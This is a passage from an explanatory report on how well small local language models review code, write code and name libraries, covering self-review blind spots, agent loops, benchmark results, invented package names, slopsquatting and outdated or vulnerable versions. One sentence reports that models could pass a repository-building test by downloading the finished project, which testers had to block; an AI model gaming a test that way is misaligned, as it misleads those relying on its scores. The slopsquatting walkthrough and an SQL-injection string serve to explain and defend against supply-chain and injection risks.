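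A false-alarm rate of 10% is also optimistic. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that the largest commercial models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of sound functions. At the rates Jin and Chen measured for yes-or-no answers, 12% of Mistral Small 24B's alarms would be right, and 7% of Llama 3.1 8B's would be. If functions were picked at random, 5% of the picks would be right.

The reviewer in the example can still help. Someone who reads only the 135 flagged functions finds 40 of the 50 faults, and about one in three of the functions they read has a fault, compared with one in twenty overall. This is worthwhile if nobody would otherwise have read the code, or if a quick test can show whether each flagged function is faulty. The ranking also helps someone who plans to read everything decide where to start.

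This kind of review isn't worthwhile if each alarm takes an hour to investigate. Acting on the alarms automatically is worse, because a model told to repair everything it flags would rewrite 95 correct functions.

### Models reviewing their own work

Asking a model to check its own answer seems like a cheap second opinion. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The blind spot is

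1 − (accuracy after its own mistake ÷ accuracy after the user's mistake)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28 ÷ 0.80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models were often able to correct themselves but didn't. Tsui attributes this to training. Most of the example conversations used to train such models contain no corrections, while those used for reasoning models contain many.

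That result is less encouraging for errors that a model makes unprompted. When Tsui presented models with their own real errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. A model probably misses such an error because it still lacks the knowledge that would have prevented it.

Opening a new chat doesn't remove the problem either. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images in a fresh conversation, without knowing which model had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

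A different model reviews an answer better than the model that wrote it, but the pair rarely beats the stronger model working alone. Zhang and Shrestha paired 12 open models of 3B to 72B and had each rewrite the other's answers where necessary. Qwen3 8B's rewrites raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in mathematics by 33.2 points, but Qwen3 8B scored 6.4 points higher than the pair when it answered the questions itself. Only 9 of 96 combinations beat the stronger model.

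The reviewer tended to follow the answer it was given. Asked how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, Llama listed the primes up to 29 and missed 31. Qwen gave the right answer, 11, when working alone. As the reviewer, it correctly stated that the list should run to 31, but then copied Llama's list and answered 10. Review by a weak model, Llama 3.2 3B, lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on code by 12 points. It works better to have both models answer separately and then compare the answers, because a disagreement shows where to check for errors. In the same study, a simple method for choosing between two independent answers beat review by 2.7 to 4.2 points and used less computation.

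*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. Most downloadable models haven't had this training.

Running the original code is a stronger check than any second reading. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a coding agent allowed to run programs issued commands in 171 of 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own fix, not the original program. The agent accepted no faulty programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones. The equivalent check for invented package names is to look them up in the registry.

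### How to set up a review

The safest approach is to turn as much of the review as possible into checking. A prompt for one pass over a Python file might read:

> Below is a Python file with numbered lines. List every place where the code opens a file without a "with" statement. For each one, give the line number and copy the line exactly. If there are none, write "none found". Don't comment on anything else, and don't suggest changes.

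1. **Ask one question per pass.** Ten questions in one prompt make it easy for the model to skip some, and nobody can tell which. Ten short prompts are affordable on a local model.
2. **Require line references.** A script should add the line numbers beforehand, because small models count badly, and then confirm that each copied line matches its number. For text, the model can copy the sentence. The reference doesn't prove that the finding is right, but it cuts the time needed to dismiss a wrong one.
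3. **Don't ask for a verdict.** "Is this code correct?" invites the unstable answers that Jin and Chen measured. It's also better to leave fixes for later, once a person has confirmed the fault.
4. **Test the reviewer first.** Running the prompt on 20 pieces known to be sound, and a few with known faults, takes minutes. If the model flags 15 of the sound ones, the question needs rewording or a different tool.
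5. **Never treat silence as approval.** "None found" means only that this pass produced no findings. In the worked example, 10 of the 865 functions without an alarm are faulty, and a small model's real miss rate on unfamiliar code may be much higher than 20%. Anything that would have needed a human reader or a test before the model's review still needs one afterwards.

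## Writing code

Small models can write a good deal of code. How well they do depends on how much has to be right at once, the model's size, and whether the model can run what it has written. In 2026, a 4B model that can run its own scripts completes about three-quarters of a set of ordinary data jobs, but a 27B model completes fewer than half of the long changes to existing software in one of the harder benchmarks.

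### Lines and functions

The smallest job is finishing a line that a programmer has started. The editor sends the model the code before and after the cursor, and the model suggests what belongs in between. This suits models of 1.5B to 7B parameters, because they answer quickly and the surrounding code already contains most of the names the line needs. The programmer can reject a bad suggestion with a glance and a keystroke.

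The next job up is a self-contained function. Hasan, Waseem and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation*, gave HumanEval and two similar sets of Python exercises to 20 coding models of 0.4B to 9B, all released between 2022 and 2024. Each model wrote ten solutions to every exercise from the description alone, without running any of them. A solution counted as right if it passed all the tests for that exercise. These are averages over the three sets:

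| Model | Released | Right on a single try | Right at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder 0.4B | February 2022 | 1% | 2% |
| InCoder 6.7B | April 2022 | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | September 2024 | 54% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | September 2024 | 59% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | September 2024 | 65% | 77% |

Better training mattered far more than size. InCoder and the largest Qwen model have almost the same number of parameters, but their scores differ by 55 points. Within the Qwen family, increasing the parameter count more than fourfold added 11 points. The models did somewhat better in Python and Java than in Go or C++, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

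These scores also show why completing single lines is so much easier. On HumanEval alone, the 1.5B Qwen model got 44% of functions right on a single try. If a function has eight lines and the errors are independent, about 90% of the lines were right, since 0.90⁸ ≈ 0.43. PolyCoder got 3% of the functions right, or about 65% of the lines by the same calculation.

That study is now out of date. Qwen reports that its 27B model from August 2026 solves 90.3% of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-competition problems, compared with 88.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that fits on one graphics card is about as good as the best commercial models of early 2026 at writing short programs from complete descriptions.

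### Scripts for data that the model can open

Much everyday programming, such as writing a script to clean, join or summarise a few files, falls between an exercise and a software project. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most thorough test of small models on this kind of work.

The fifteen tasks come from a city-transport project in which the researchers took part. They involve choosing and reshaping European city statistics, cleaning a public-transport timetable, matching cultural sites to their nearest stop, grouping similar cities, or producing a report with two charts. The data contains deliberate traps. For example, timetables normally write ten past one the next morning as 25:10:00, which a careless cleaning script would delete as an error.

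Each model attempted the tasks in three ways:

- **One reply.** The model saw only the task description and had to return every file at once.
- **One reply with a summary of the data.** The prompt also listed the input files' column names and types and their first three rows.
- **A workspace.** The model worked in a folder that held the input files. It could read, write and edit files, run commands, and submit when it was ready. It had no internet access.

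A program then checked the resulting files for the right columns, values and rules, and ran the scripts where a task required one. The model never saw the verdict. Sixteen set-ups of local models, fifteen tasks, three conditions and five repetitions make 3,600 attempts, all on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. These are the results at about 4 bits per weight:

| Model | One reply | With data summary | Workspace | Median time in workspace |
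|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 4.0% | 8.0% | 10.7% | 40 s |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.0% | 21.3% | 77.3% | 30 s |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 28.0% | 32.0% | 80.0% | 43 s |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 62.7% | 77.3% | 98.7% | 79 s |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 62.7% | 76.0% | 97.3% | 26 s |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.3% | 81.3% | 93.3% | 45 s |
| Gemma 4 12B | 52.0% | 70.7% | 81.3% | – |

The 2B model passed 8 of its 75 workspace attempts, and the top-scoring 27B model passed 74. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a hosted model with 552 billion parameters, passed all fifteen tasks in a single reply. A 27B model that could run its code nearly matched it.

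The 4B and 9B models scored too close together to rank on only fifteen tasks, and the 95% interval for the 4B model runs from 57% to 93%. A model with an 80% pass rate can still be unreliable. On average, the 9B model had a 60% chance of passing the same task five times in a row, compared with 93% for Qwen3.5 27B. Storing the weights at 4 bits did not visibly lower scores, since the 9B model scored 81.3% at 16 bits and the 4B model scored lower at 16 bits than at 4.

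Size wasn't enough without suitable training. Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) passed 34.7% of its workspace attempts and Phi-4 (14B) passed 48.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, passed one of 75, fewer than it passed when answering in a single reply.

One task stayed hard for every size of Qwen model. It asked for a query in SPARQL, a language for searching databases of linked facts, to find cultural sites in Wikidata. The workspace had no connection to Wikidata, so the models could at best check the query's grammar and never saw a result. They passed 14 of 40 attempts (35%), slightly below the 37.5% for a single reply with a data summary, and the 2B and 4B models never passed. Of the 26 failed queries, 17 didn't return the names or coordinates that the task required, and nine weren't valid SPARQL.

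The workspace did help models convert a file of cultural sites into a clean table. All 55 single replies from the Qwen models failed, including those from the 16-bit versions. In the workspace, 45 of 55 attempts passed, because a model could run its converter and count the rows.

The study covers one field, and all its tasks produce files that a program can check. Eleven of the fifteen tasks were also too easy to show differences among the models of 9B and above.

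### Running the code and trying again

The gain comes from a loop that any programmer would recognise:

1. The model writes a script and saves it in the folder.
2. The agent program, which is the software that carries out the model's requests, runs the script. It adds the output or the error message to the text that the model reads next.
3. The model corrects the script and runs it again.
4. When the script finishes, the model opens the file it produced and compares it with the request.
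5. The model submits its work, or the agent program stops it at a preset limit.

Running its code lets a model read information it would otherwise have to recall. Suppose its script looks for a column named `stop_latitude` in a timetable, but the column is named `stop_lat`. Python stops with `KeyError: 'stop_latitude'`. The model then prints the header row, finds the right name and changes one word. If it had to write the script in a single reply, it would have to guess the name, and the script would fail if the guess was wrong.

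García-Carrasco's team sorted the failures of the eight 4-bit Qwen models, which made 600 attempts in each condition:

| Failure | One reply | Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Script crashed | 158 | 2 |
| Wrong logic | 116 | 44 |
| Output file unreadable | 16 | 23 |
| Malformed or endlessly repeated tool calls | 0 | 31 |
| Other | 48 | 15 |
| All failures | 338 | 115 |

Crashes almost disappear because they are obvious. Logic errors decrease less, because a script with the wrong filter still runs and someone has to notice that the result looks odd. The number of unreadable files doesn't fall at all. In one task, all seven workspace failures came from labels that contained commas. The models wrote these labels to a comma-separated file without quotation marks, so the columns no longer lined up. Reopening the finished file in the program that will use it would have exposed the fault.

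The 2B model made all the malformed and repeated calls. It couldn't keep to the format for requesting a command, so the loop returned little it could use.

The loop uses more computation. A workspace attempt used a median of 110,000 tokens and twelve calls to the model, compared with 2,100 tokens and one call for a single reply. It took 41 seconds on the graphics card, compared with 13 for a single reply. The extra text doesn't explain the gain, because attempts at the same task that produced more text succeeded less often.

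Anyone can copy this set-up with a coding agent and a spare copy of the files. The prompt should include the column names and a few sample rows. Adding these alone raised the pooled score for single replies from 43.7% to 55.5%. The prompt should also tell the model to reopen its output and check it against a short list of requirements, such as the expected number of rows. The agent also needs limits, because a stuck model can repeat itself for hours. In the study, each command had 60 seconds to run, and an attempt ended after eight repeated failures of the same call.

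In trial runs, Qwen3.8 27B used up its whole reply on about 65,000 characters of reasoning and returned no answer, so the researchers set its reasoning effort to medium. Qwen warns that setting the effort too low can lose more time to failed attempts than it saves.

### Changes across a repository

Changing a repository, the full set of files in a software project, requires finding the right files, understanding how they depend on one another, and editing several without breaking the rest. The best-known test of this is SWE-bench, which gives a model a real bug report from GitHub and the project as it stood at the time. The model's change counts as a fix if it passes tests that the model can't see. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 bugs that people checked for fairness.

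Olmedo (2025) reports in *mini-coder* that Qwen3 4B solved 4.0% of SWE-bench Verified. A 4B model trained on 400,000 recorded runs of a larger coding model solved 26.8%, and a 1.7B version solved 18.6%. Qwen3 Coder, a 30B model with 3B active parameters, solved 33.2%. With a hundred attempts at each bug, the 1.7B model found at least one working fix for half of the bugs. This is less useful in practice because hidden tests picked out the working fix, and a programmer with a new bug has no such tests.

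*Devstral* (Rozière, Neubig and colleagues, 2025) reports that Devstral Small, a 24B model that the French company Mistral trained for this work in 2025, scored 46.8%. Raising the limit from 30 to 50 rounds of actions lifted the score from 36.8% to 46.8%, but raising it to 100 added nothing. Making several fresh attempts helped more. The model fixed 43.2% of the bugs in one attempt, and 62.0% at least once in four attempts. If every bug were equally hard and the attempts independent, four attempts would have fixed about 90% (1 − 0.568⁴), so the model must have failed on many bugs every time.

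Scores then rose quickly. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-bench Verified* lists 68% for Devstral Small 2 (24B) and 72.4% for Qwen3.5 27B in April 2026. Edwards (2025) reported in *A new open-weights AI coding model is closing in on proprietary options* that Devstral 2, a 123B model, had scored 72.2% in December 2025. By April 2026, the benchmark had become a poor guide. Its bugs and their fixes are public, so models may have been trained on them, and OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026.

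Newer tests give lower scores. Qwen's figures for its own 27B models cover several scales of work:

| Benchmark | What the model must do | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve a competition problem | 83.9% | 90.3% | 88.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Finish a job at the command line | 63.4% | 73.0% | 78.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make a change in a repository | 53.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
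| NL2Repo | Build a repository from a description | 36.2% | 42.3% | 47.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Make a long change in a repository | 13.3% | 42.2% | – |

Qwen's lead over Opus on SWE-bench Pro is uncertain because Qwen corrected some faulty tasks before testing its own models but used Anthropic's reported score for Opus.

The DeepSWE benchmark distinguishes between models best. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, people wrote its tasks and tests from scratch, so the answers weren't already public, and the solutions take about 5.5 times as many lines as those in SWE-bench Pro. One task is to add step sizes to array slicing in a programming language, as in `value[start:end:step]`. Qwen3.6-27B matched Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro but solved about one in eight DeepSWE tasks.

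| Model | Size | DeepSWE | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model, November 2026 | not public | 74.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | not public | 70% | DeepSWE |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not public | 58% | DeepSWE |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4B, 3.4B active | 48.2% | Thinking Machines |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 42.2% | Qwen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not public | 32% | DeepSWE |
| GPT-5.4 mini | not public | 24% | DeepSWE |
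| Gemini 3 Flash | not public | 5% | DeepSWE |

The top score comes from LLM Reference, which collects published results, and the score for Inkling 2 Mini comes from Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). The DeepSWE site ran its models in spring 2026 with one simple agent program, while the developers of the two laptop models used their own set-ups. The six-point gap between Inkling and Qwen is about seven of the benchmark's 113 tasks, too few to say which is better. But a laptop model of late 2026 clearly performs about as well as the mid-range hosted models of spring 2026, and well below today's best hosted models.

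An independent comparison points the same way, although it covers more than code. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) scores both laptop models at 20 on the company's current index and GPT-6 Luna, a hosted model that costs $0.15 per task, at 28. (Qwen's August score of 52 came from an older version of the index.) Qwen3.8 27B wrote about 110,000 tokens per task, which would take about 77 minutes at the 23.7 tokens per second that Meta measured for its similar-sized model on a MacBook.

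The loop can take far more tokens and rounds on large projects. On SWE-rebench, an independent test on recent bugs, Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80B model with 3B active parameters, used an average of 8.12 million tokens and 154 rounds per problem.

### What passing the tests leaves out

Suppose a project has a function `find_customers(name)`, and someone asks a model to make it search the company's new database. The model replaces it with this:

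```python
def find_customers(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

It also writes two tests, one for a customer who exists and one for a customer who doesn't. Both pass, and the function can still be wrong in four ways:

- **Changed signature.** The old function took only a name. Any other file that calls it the old way now crashes, and the project's tests reveal this only if they run that file.
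- **Unhandled case.** The apostrophe in "O'Brien" ends the quoted text early, so the search fails.
- **Security fault.** Anyone who types `' OR '1'='1` into the search box gets the entire customer list.
- **Duplicated functionality.** Another file may already contain a safe customer search. The project then has two, and a later correction to one won't reach the other.

Passing the name to the database separately, with `db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))`, fixes the unhandled case and the security fault. A model that has read the rest of the project could avoid the other two problems. Retrying doesn't help if the tests don't check for any of these problems.

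Exercises such as those in HumanEval have no surrounding project, so they can't test whether a model changes an existing function's signature or duplicates code. They also come with a complete description and ready-made tests. In a real project, much of the work is deciding what the function should do. A model that solves 90% of exercises may therefore need correcting on far more than one in ten real requests.

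Repository benchmarks catch more broken callers, but they don't measure whether a maintainer would want the code. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two rates for each model. The basic rate counts solutions that work, and the "tasteful" rate counts those that also meet design preferences for the task and satisfy a judge of code quality. GPT-5.5 had a basic rate of 56.8% and a tasteful rate of 15.9%, so only 28% of its working solutions were also acceptable in style and design. Claude Fable 5 had rates of 46.5% and 29.1%, so 63% of its working solutions were acceptable. Both are among the strongest hosted models of mid-2026, and a 27B model is unlikely to do better.

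A model can also pass a coding test without writing the code. When Qwen tested its models on building a repository from a description, it had to block commands that would have downloaded the finished project.

### Where small models still fail at code

Small models became able to write short functions in 2024, whereas those that ran on a personal computer in 2022 generally failed at code. A model of about 1.5B was enough if a person tested each result, and about 7B was enough for the first answer to be right more often than not on harder exercises. For scripts that process files the model can open, the smallest workable size in 2026 is about 4B, provided that the model has learned to use tools and can run its code. Between mid-2025 and April 2026, models of 24B to 27B went from fixing less than half of ordinary bugs in a repository to fixing more than half.

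The old warning still applies to models of 2B and below working as agents, and to any small model that must write a whole script in one reply. Models of 4B to 14B remain a poor choice for repository work, although the evidence on them is older and more limited. 27B models fail at long changes more often than they succeed.

Models of every size have the same problem with code that can't be run where they are working, such as a query for a database on another network or a script that controls a factory machine. They may also call functions or install packages that don't exist when they barely know a library. In those cases the programmer has to run the code elsewhere and paste the error message back into the prompt.

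## Invented packages and outdated library calls

Most programs rely on libraries, which are collections of functions that other programmers have published. Python programmers install them as packages from a public registry, PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use another, npm. A small model has to recall the names of the package, its functions and their arguments unless the prompt supplies them, so it can get library calls wrong even when the code's logic is sound.

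### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package | `@opentelemetry/auto` instead of `@opentelemetry/sdk-node` | Installation fails, unless somebody has registered the name |
| Invented function | `pd.read_spreadsheet("sales.xlsx")` instead of `pd.read_excel` | The program stops at that line |
| Wrong function | `stats.skew(x)` in a task that asks for kurtosis | The program runs and returns the wrong number |
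| Anachronistic call | `sales.append(row)`, which pandas removed in version 2.0 | This one crashes, but many others run |

Invented packages and functions usually cause an error on the first run, because the installer or Python can't find the name. A call to a real but wrong function can run without an error. In an example from *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model had to calculate skewness and kurtosis, two measures of a distribution's shape, but it called the skewness function for both. Each line returned a plausible number.

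An anachronistic call is valid in another version of the library but not in the one in use. Many such calls still run, because libraries tend to keep an outdated function working for several releases. By default, Python shows deprecation warnings only for calls in the main script, not in files that the script imports. Some functions accept any named argument and ignore the ones they no longer use.

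A call can also stay valid while its effect changes. In older versions of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, `KMeans(n_clusters=5)` tried ten starting points when sorting data into five groups and kept the best result. Since version 1.4 it has used one starting point, so the same code may produce different groups.

Wu and colleagues measured how often code that passes its tests uses an outdated function. They gave 82 tasks to Llama 3.1 8B, each of which could be solved with either a current function or an outdated one. The model's code passed the tests on 25 tasks, and 7 of those solutions used an outdated function. When the model had to update existing code for a different library version, 53 solutions passed and 18 of them used an outdated function.

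All four errors have the same source. Training data contains code for many versions of a library, usually without version labels. As Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) explain in *LibEvoBench*, training compresses all of it into one set of weights that doesn't keep the versions separate. If a function has changed, the model tends to use the form with more examples, even when the newer form was also in the data. If the model barely learned a function, it may substitute a more common one or invent a name that fits the library's naming style, such as `read_spreadsheet`.

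Models get package names wrong in much the same way. They try to install internal modules of the JavaScript framework Ember, such as `@ember/service`, which look like separate packages but come only inside Ember's main package. In Python, the package imported as `sklearn` is installed as `scikit-learn`, and tutorials often confuse import names with package names.

### How often models invent packages

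*We Have a Package for You!* (2025), by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, is the standard measurement of package hallucination, which means naming a package that doesn't exist. Sixteen models from 2023 and 2024 wrote 576,000 pieces of code. Of the packages named by commercial models, 5.2% didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

In April 2026, Churilov ran the Python and JavaScript prompts from that study on five newer models (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4 mini) of the packages didn't exist. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the four commercial models. Open weights therefore don't explain the high rates of 2024. Churilov didn't test any laptop models and expects that smaller models may still have rates like those of 2024.

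The models invented 2.3% to 3.1% of the packages for questions that people had posted on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and about 5% for questions that a language model had written. All five models invented more Python packages than JavaScript ones, the reverse of the 2024 result.

Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted an `import` name as an invented package if no package had the same name, even when the code was correct. After Churilov stopped counting these and checked every name against the live registries, each model's rate of invented packages fell by about a fifth. The 2024 figures may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

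Models from different companies often invent the same package names. All five models invented the same 104, of which 88 were for Python and 16 for JavaScript. More than half of these differ by a single character from the name of a real package. This is probably because the companies train on the same public tutorials and documentation, so better training at one company wouldn't remove these names from the other models.

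### How attackers use invented names

A misremembered package name would be a minor nuisance if nobody could register it. Since anyone with an email address can, an attack called slopsquatting is possible:

1. The attacker asks a model thousands of programming questions and collects the package names that don't exist. Churilov spent about $1,160 on the fees for a survey of this kind.
2. The attacker registers a malicious package under each name. Registration is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload.
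3. A programmer asks a model a similar question, receives code that names the package, and installs it.
4. The attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. It may do so during installation, before the programmer has run anything.

An attacker who targets users of an open-weight model can download the same file and collect its invented package names without paying fees. The weights don't change after release, so the names should stay useful for as long as people run that model. The model's developer also can't filter out a dangerous name for everyone, as the provider of a hosted model can.

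About six months after the five models invented 2,282 package names, people had registered only 25 of them (1.1%). At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers from using the names.

His list of the names that all five models shared had been made public by mistake, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names had a new owner, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

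The registries also block some names. When their security staff and the security company Socket reviewed an earlier version of the list, they judged that an outsider could register 53 of its roughly 140 names. At least 23 packages that the models suggested had once existed and contained malware, but the registries had since removed them. Today an invented name will most likely cause only an installation error, but in rare cases it can install malware that exposes every password on the machine.

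### Package names from models of 1B to 8B

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight small models in four programming languages. They took the 1,000 most popular packages in each language, had GPT-4o mini turn each description into a programming request, and asked the models which packages would help. These are the shares of names that didn't exist:

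| Model | Python | JavaScript | All four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 24.1% | 33.7% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 35.6% | 30.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 40.4% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.2% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1% | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 12.6% | 10.2% | 20.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4% | 7.6% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 24.5% | 29.7% |

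The other two languages are Ruby and Rust, where most of the models did worse. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 points lower.

These rates aren't comparable with the 3.6% to 5.0% for the five hosted models, because Djire and colleagues asked for a list of packages, while Churilov extracted the names from ordinary answers to programming questions. A request for a list encourages a model to keep going after it has run out of names it learned. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, 47.9% of all names were invented, but the average share per prompt was 30.0%, because longer lists contained a larger share of invented names.

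The models are also old by late-2026 standards: the newest, Gemma 3, dates from 2025. No measurement of this kind covers Gemma 4 or the recent 27B models. They may well do better, but their makers' coding scores don't show whether they do, because those tests rarely depend on obscure packages.

A wrong package name in the prompt makes small models much less reliable. When researchers told the models to install and use packages that didn't exist, Mistral 7B's package hallucination rate in Python rose from 12.4% to 65.6%. So anyone who copies an invented package name from one model's answer into another model's prompt may get confident instructions for using it.

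A modest rate per package becomes a large one per project. By the same arithmetic as for steps that must all be right, the chance of at least one invented name among n packages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, if the model invents each one independently with probability p. With six packages:

- at 5%, close to GPT-5.4 mini's rate: 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%
- at 18%, close to Gemma 3 4B's rate: 1 − 0.82⁶ ≈ 70%

The 70% is probably too high for ordinary code, since the 18% comes from lists. The formula also simplifies by treating the packages as independent. A model will almost never get the name of a package like `numpy` wrong, so the formula greatly overstates the risk for a project with six famous packages and understates it for one with six obscure packages.

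### Calls from the wrong version

LibEvoBench is the largest test of whether models can distinguish between versions of a library. It covers 29 versions of three Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Cipollone and colleagues collected code from public projects that state which version they use, deleted one library call from each piece, and asked models to supply the missing call. They separated stable functions, which are the same in every version, from evolving functions, which a library had added, removed or changed.

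The researchers then added a short description of the missing function to the prompt, with the function's name blanked out, which raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding the library version as well brought no further gain. With reasoning switched on, three hosted models gained 1.7 to 2.8 points from the version number, so writing "use PyTorch 2.4" in a prompt does very little by itself.

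The answers for evolving PyTorch functions show which errors replaced the right call, even though the prompt stated the version:

| Model | Right function | Real but wrong function | Function from another version | Function that never existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 40.0% | 25.8% | 2.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 62.6% | 17.4% | 0.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.4% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

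About a quarter of the 35B model's answers were real functions that didn't do the job, and most of those would run. Functions from another version were rare, but this doesn't mean that the models track versions, because when they were unsure they tended to pick common functions that exist in nearly every version.

Version errors are more common in the arguments. When Qwen3.5 35B wrote out all the arguments of a PyTorch function from memory, 10% belonged to another version and 39% had never existed. When it only had to complete a call to a function named in the prompt, the figures were 0.7% and 7%, apparently because it left out uncertain arguments. Short calls that rely on the defaults are therefore safer, if the defaults suit the task.

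Larger models score higher but don't handle library changes any better. From the oldest releases to the newest, scores on evolving functions fell at almost the same rate for the 35B, 122B and 397B versions of Qwen3.5, while scores on stable functions stayed flat. Three hosted models also did worse on the newer releases, even though their knowledge cutoffs were later than every release in the test. The researchers attribute this to older releases being used in more code at the time of training.

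Supplying the documentation works much better than naming the version. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, ten of them between 1.3B and 34B parameters, on 270 changes to Python libraries made after the models' training data ended. They asked each model for a working example of each changed function. With only a short notice of the change, 74.6% of the examples made some use of the new form, and 42.55% of those ran. With the full documentation in the prompt, the figures were 92.9% and 66.36%. Multiplying the two rates shows that the share of all examples that made some use of the new form and ran rose from about 32% to about 62%.

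The published counts also show what this did for models of different sizes. These are the examples, out of 270, that used the new form and ran:

| Model | Short notice | Full documentation | Documentation plus reasoning and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 73 | 167 | 165 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 80 | 184 | 196 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 114 | 187 | 200 |
| GPT-4o mini | 153 | 195 | 215 |

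A 1.3B model given the documentation produced more working examples than GPT-4o mini given only the notice. The documentation also nearly closed the gap between the 6.7B and 33B models. An example that runs can still give a wrong result, so these counts are an upper limit on the number of correct examples.

The last column shows the results with added instructions to reason before writing and to check the code against the documentation afterwards. Across all 11 models, the share of new-form examples that ran rose from 66.4% to 73.9%. The study reports this 7.5-percentage-point rise as an 11.33% improvement, which is the relative gain. Most of the benefit came from the checking, which is easier than ordinary self-review because the model can compare its code with the documentation.

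Models had more trouble with changes to an existing function's arguments than with new functions. With documentation, 58% of the examples for changed functions ran, compared with 64% for new functions and 77% for replacements of outdated ones. Sometimes a model ignored the documentation. NumPy 2.0 introduced `unique_values`, for example, but GPT-4o mini called the older `unique` function and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`.

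Small models do badly at writing code for real projects, which combine several libraries, each at its own version. Wu and colleagues gave models a task and an exact list of installed versions, then ran the code in that environment. Llama 3.1 8B passed 14.6% of the tasks, and four older code models of 7B to 15B passed fewer than 1%. Versions account for only part of this, because the tasks are also hard in other ways. When Llama had to adapt working code written for a different set of versions, it passed 42.5%. A working example from the same project is therefore worth pasting into the prompt, even if it is out of date.

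### Versions with known security flaws

Models also choose versions when they list packages to install. An entry such as `requests==2.31.0` pins a package, so the installer must use exactly that release. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and looked up the resulting versions in a database of published security flaws.

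Qwen3-30B, which has 3 billion active parameters, was the only one of the ten models that would fit on a personal computer. When it listed library versions in a separate `requirements.txt` file, the usual place for them, 44.3% of its answers contained at least one version with a known flaw, the highest rate of the ten. When it put versions in comments next to the code instead, the rate was 36.7%, the lowest of the ten. The rate was probably higher with the file because the model gave versions for 59% of the libraries there, compared with 27% in the comments.

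Pinned versions account for only part of the figure. When a model gave no version, the researchers assumed the newest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases also had known flaws. Llama 4 Scout pinned under 8% of the libraries in its `requirements.txt` files, yet 21.8% of its answers were affected. The count also includes flaws in parts of a library that the program never uses.

The models tended to choose the same old releases. Version 2.31.0 made up 75% of the pins for `requests`, a library for fetching web pages. The typical pinned version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff. The models suggested the affected versions even though at least 72% of the flaws were public before the cutoff.

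In about 11% of cases, the version that a model wrote next to the code matched no published release, so it couldn't be installed. Several models specified version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, whose real releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

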